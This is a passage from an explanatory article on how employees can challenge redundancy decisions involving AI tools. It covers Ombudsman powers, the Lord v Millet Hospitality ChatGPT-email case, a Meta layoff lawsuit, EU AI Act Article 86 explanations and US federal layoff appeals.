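- No chance to comment. If the agency relied on damaging information that Ana didn't know about, it may have needed to show it to her first.
- Missing reasons. She should be able to understand the basis for the decision, and "not sufficiently aligned" doesn't tell her.

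An Ombudsman can also conclude that a decision was unreasonable, discriminatory or wrong. The agency has to show that its decision was sound, including any part AI played, and it may not persuade the Ombudsman if its records are incomplete. The Ombudsman can compel anyone, including a software supplier, to provide documents, even if they are bound by secrecy. But an Ombudsman can only recommend a remedy, and can't order the agency to pay Ana or give her a job.

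### No ruling decides the point

No court or tribunal in New Zealand, Australia or the United Kingdom appears to have decided whether an employer can rely on an AI comparison of positions in a redundancy. The March ruling against Fire and Emergency was about consultation.

The closest decision is an Australian one, *Lord v Millet Hospitality Geelong* (2025), in which a business owner used ChatGPT to write to his housekeeping supervisor about her redundancy. CG Law's *Dismissed by ChatGPT* quotes the email, which announced a "difficult decision" to remove her position, offered to discuss other roles, and said the business would go ahead "as planned" if she didn't reply. The owner said that English wasn't his first language and that the email didn't necessarily convey what he meant. The Fair Work Commission found that he had decided before consulting her and that the dismissal was unfair. McCullough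 Robertson's *AI & ERS* (2025) describes the offer of consultation as "illusory" and says that relying on ChatGPT was no excuse.

In that case, ChatGPT only wrote the letter and had no part in choosing whose job was cut. But the ruling suggests that an employer who acts on a tool's output can't later disown it, and an agency that told Ana "the software left it out" would be trying something similar.

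Avado, a training company, describes a British claim by a worker named Manjang, whose account a company deactivated without a clear human check. The claim ended without a final ruling, and British lawyers are preparing for more cases. Rhodes and Hornsey (2026), in *Generative AI and dismissal*, expect tribunals to treat prompts, uploaded documents and outputs as evidence that employers must disclose. They write about misconduct, where an employer must show that it genuinely believed the employee was guilty. They argue that a manager who adopts a chatbot's conclusion may struggle to prove their own belief. Redundancy law has no such requirement, but a tribunal could test Ana's assessor in the same way, by comparing the output with what the assessor wrote.

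The case most likely to produce a ruling on selection is a US lawsuit that 26 Meta workers filed in July 2026 over the company's plan to lay off about 8,000 people. Fortune's *Meta workers sue over AI layoff math* (2026) reports their claim that Meta selected people using AI systems and data such as keystrokes and AI usage, and that this disproportionately affected staff on medical, parental or family leave. Staff on leave aren't typing, so the systems would have less data on them. Meta denies the allegations and says that people made the decisions, according to Herrington Carmichael's *Beware of Using AI in Redundancy Processes*. A judge refused to halt the layoffs, but Carlton Fields' *Lawsuit challenges Meta's use of artificial intelligence to make layoff decisions* notes that the judge has yet to decide the merits.

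### Explanations in Europe and appeals in America

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation makes a decision about them based on a high-risk AI system's output. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must then clearly explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right will probably be of little use to employees until the high-risk rules for employment systems take effect in December 2027.

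A Dutch civil servant in Ana's position couldn't use Article 86 if the ministry's software qualified for the exemption for preparatory tools. New Zealand's right to reasons applies to a public agency's decision whatever software was involved. But unlike the Official Information Act, Article 86 also binds many private employers. Neither right reinstates anyone, so an employee whose explanation shows that the decision was seriously flawed still needs a claim under employment law.

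US federal employees can challenge the result of a layoff decision directly. Someone who loses their job in a reduction in force has traditionally had 30 days to appeal to the Merit Systems Protection Board, a tribunal separate from the employing agency, unless a union contract sends the case to arbitration. The agency must prove that it followed the layoff rules, including the rule for deciding which jobs are interchangeable. If software wrongly grouped two jobs, the employee can challenge the grouping without proving that anyone used AI, and may win reinstatement with back pay. In February 2026 the Office of Personnel Management, which helps other agencies run their layoffs, proposed hearing these appeals itself in place of the independent board.
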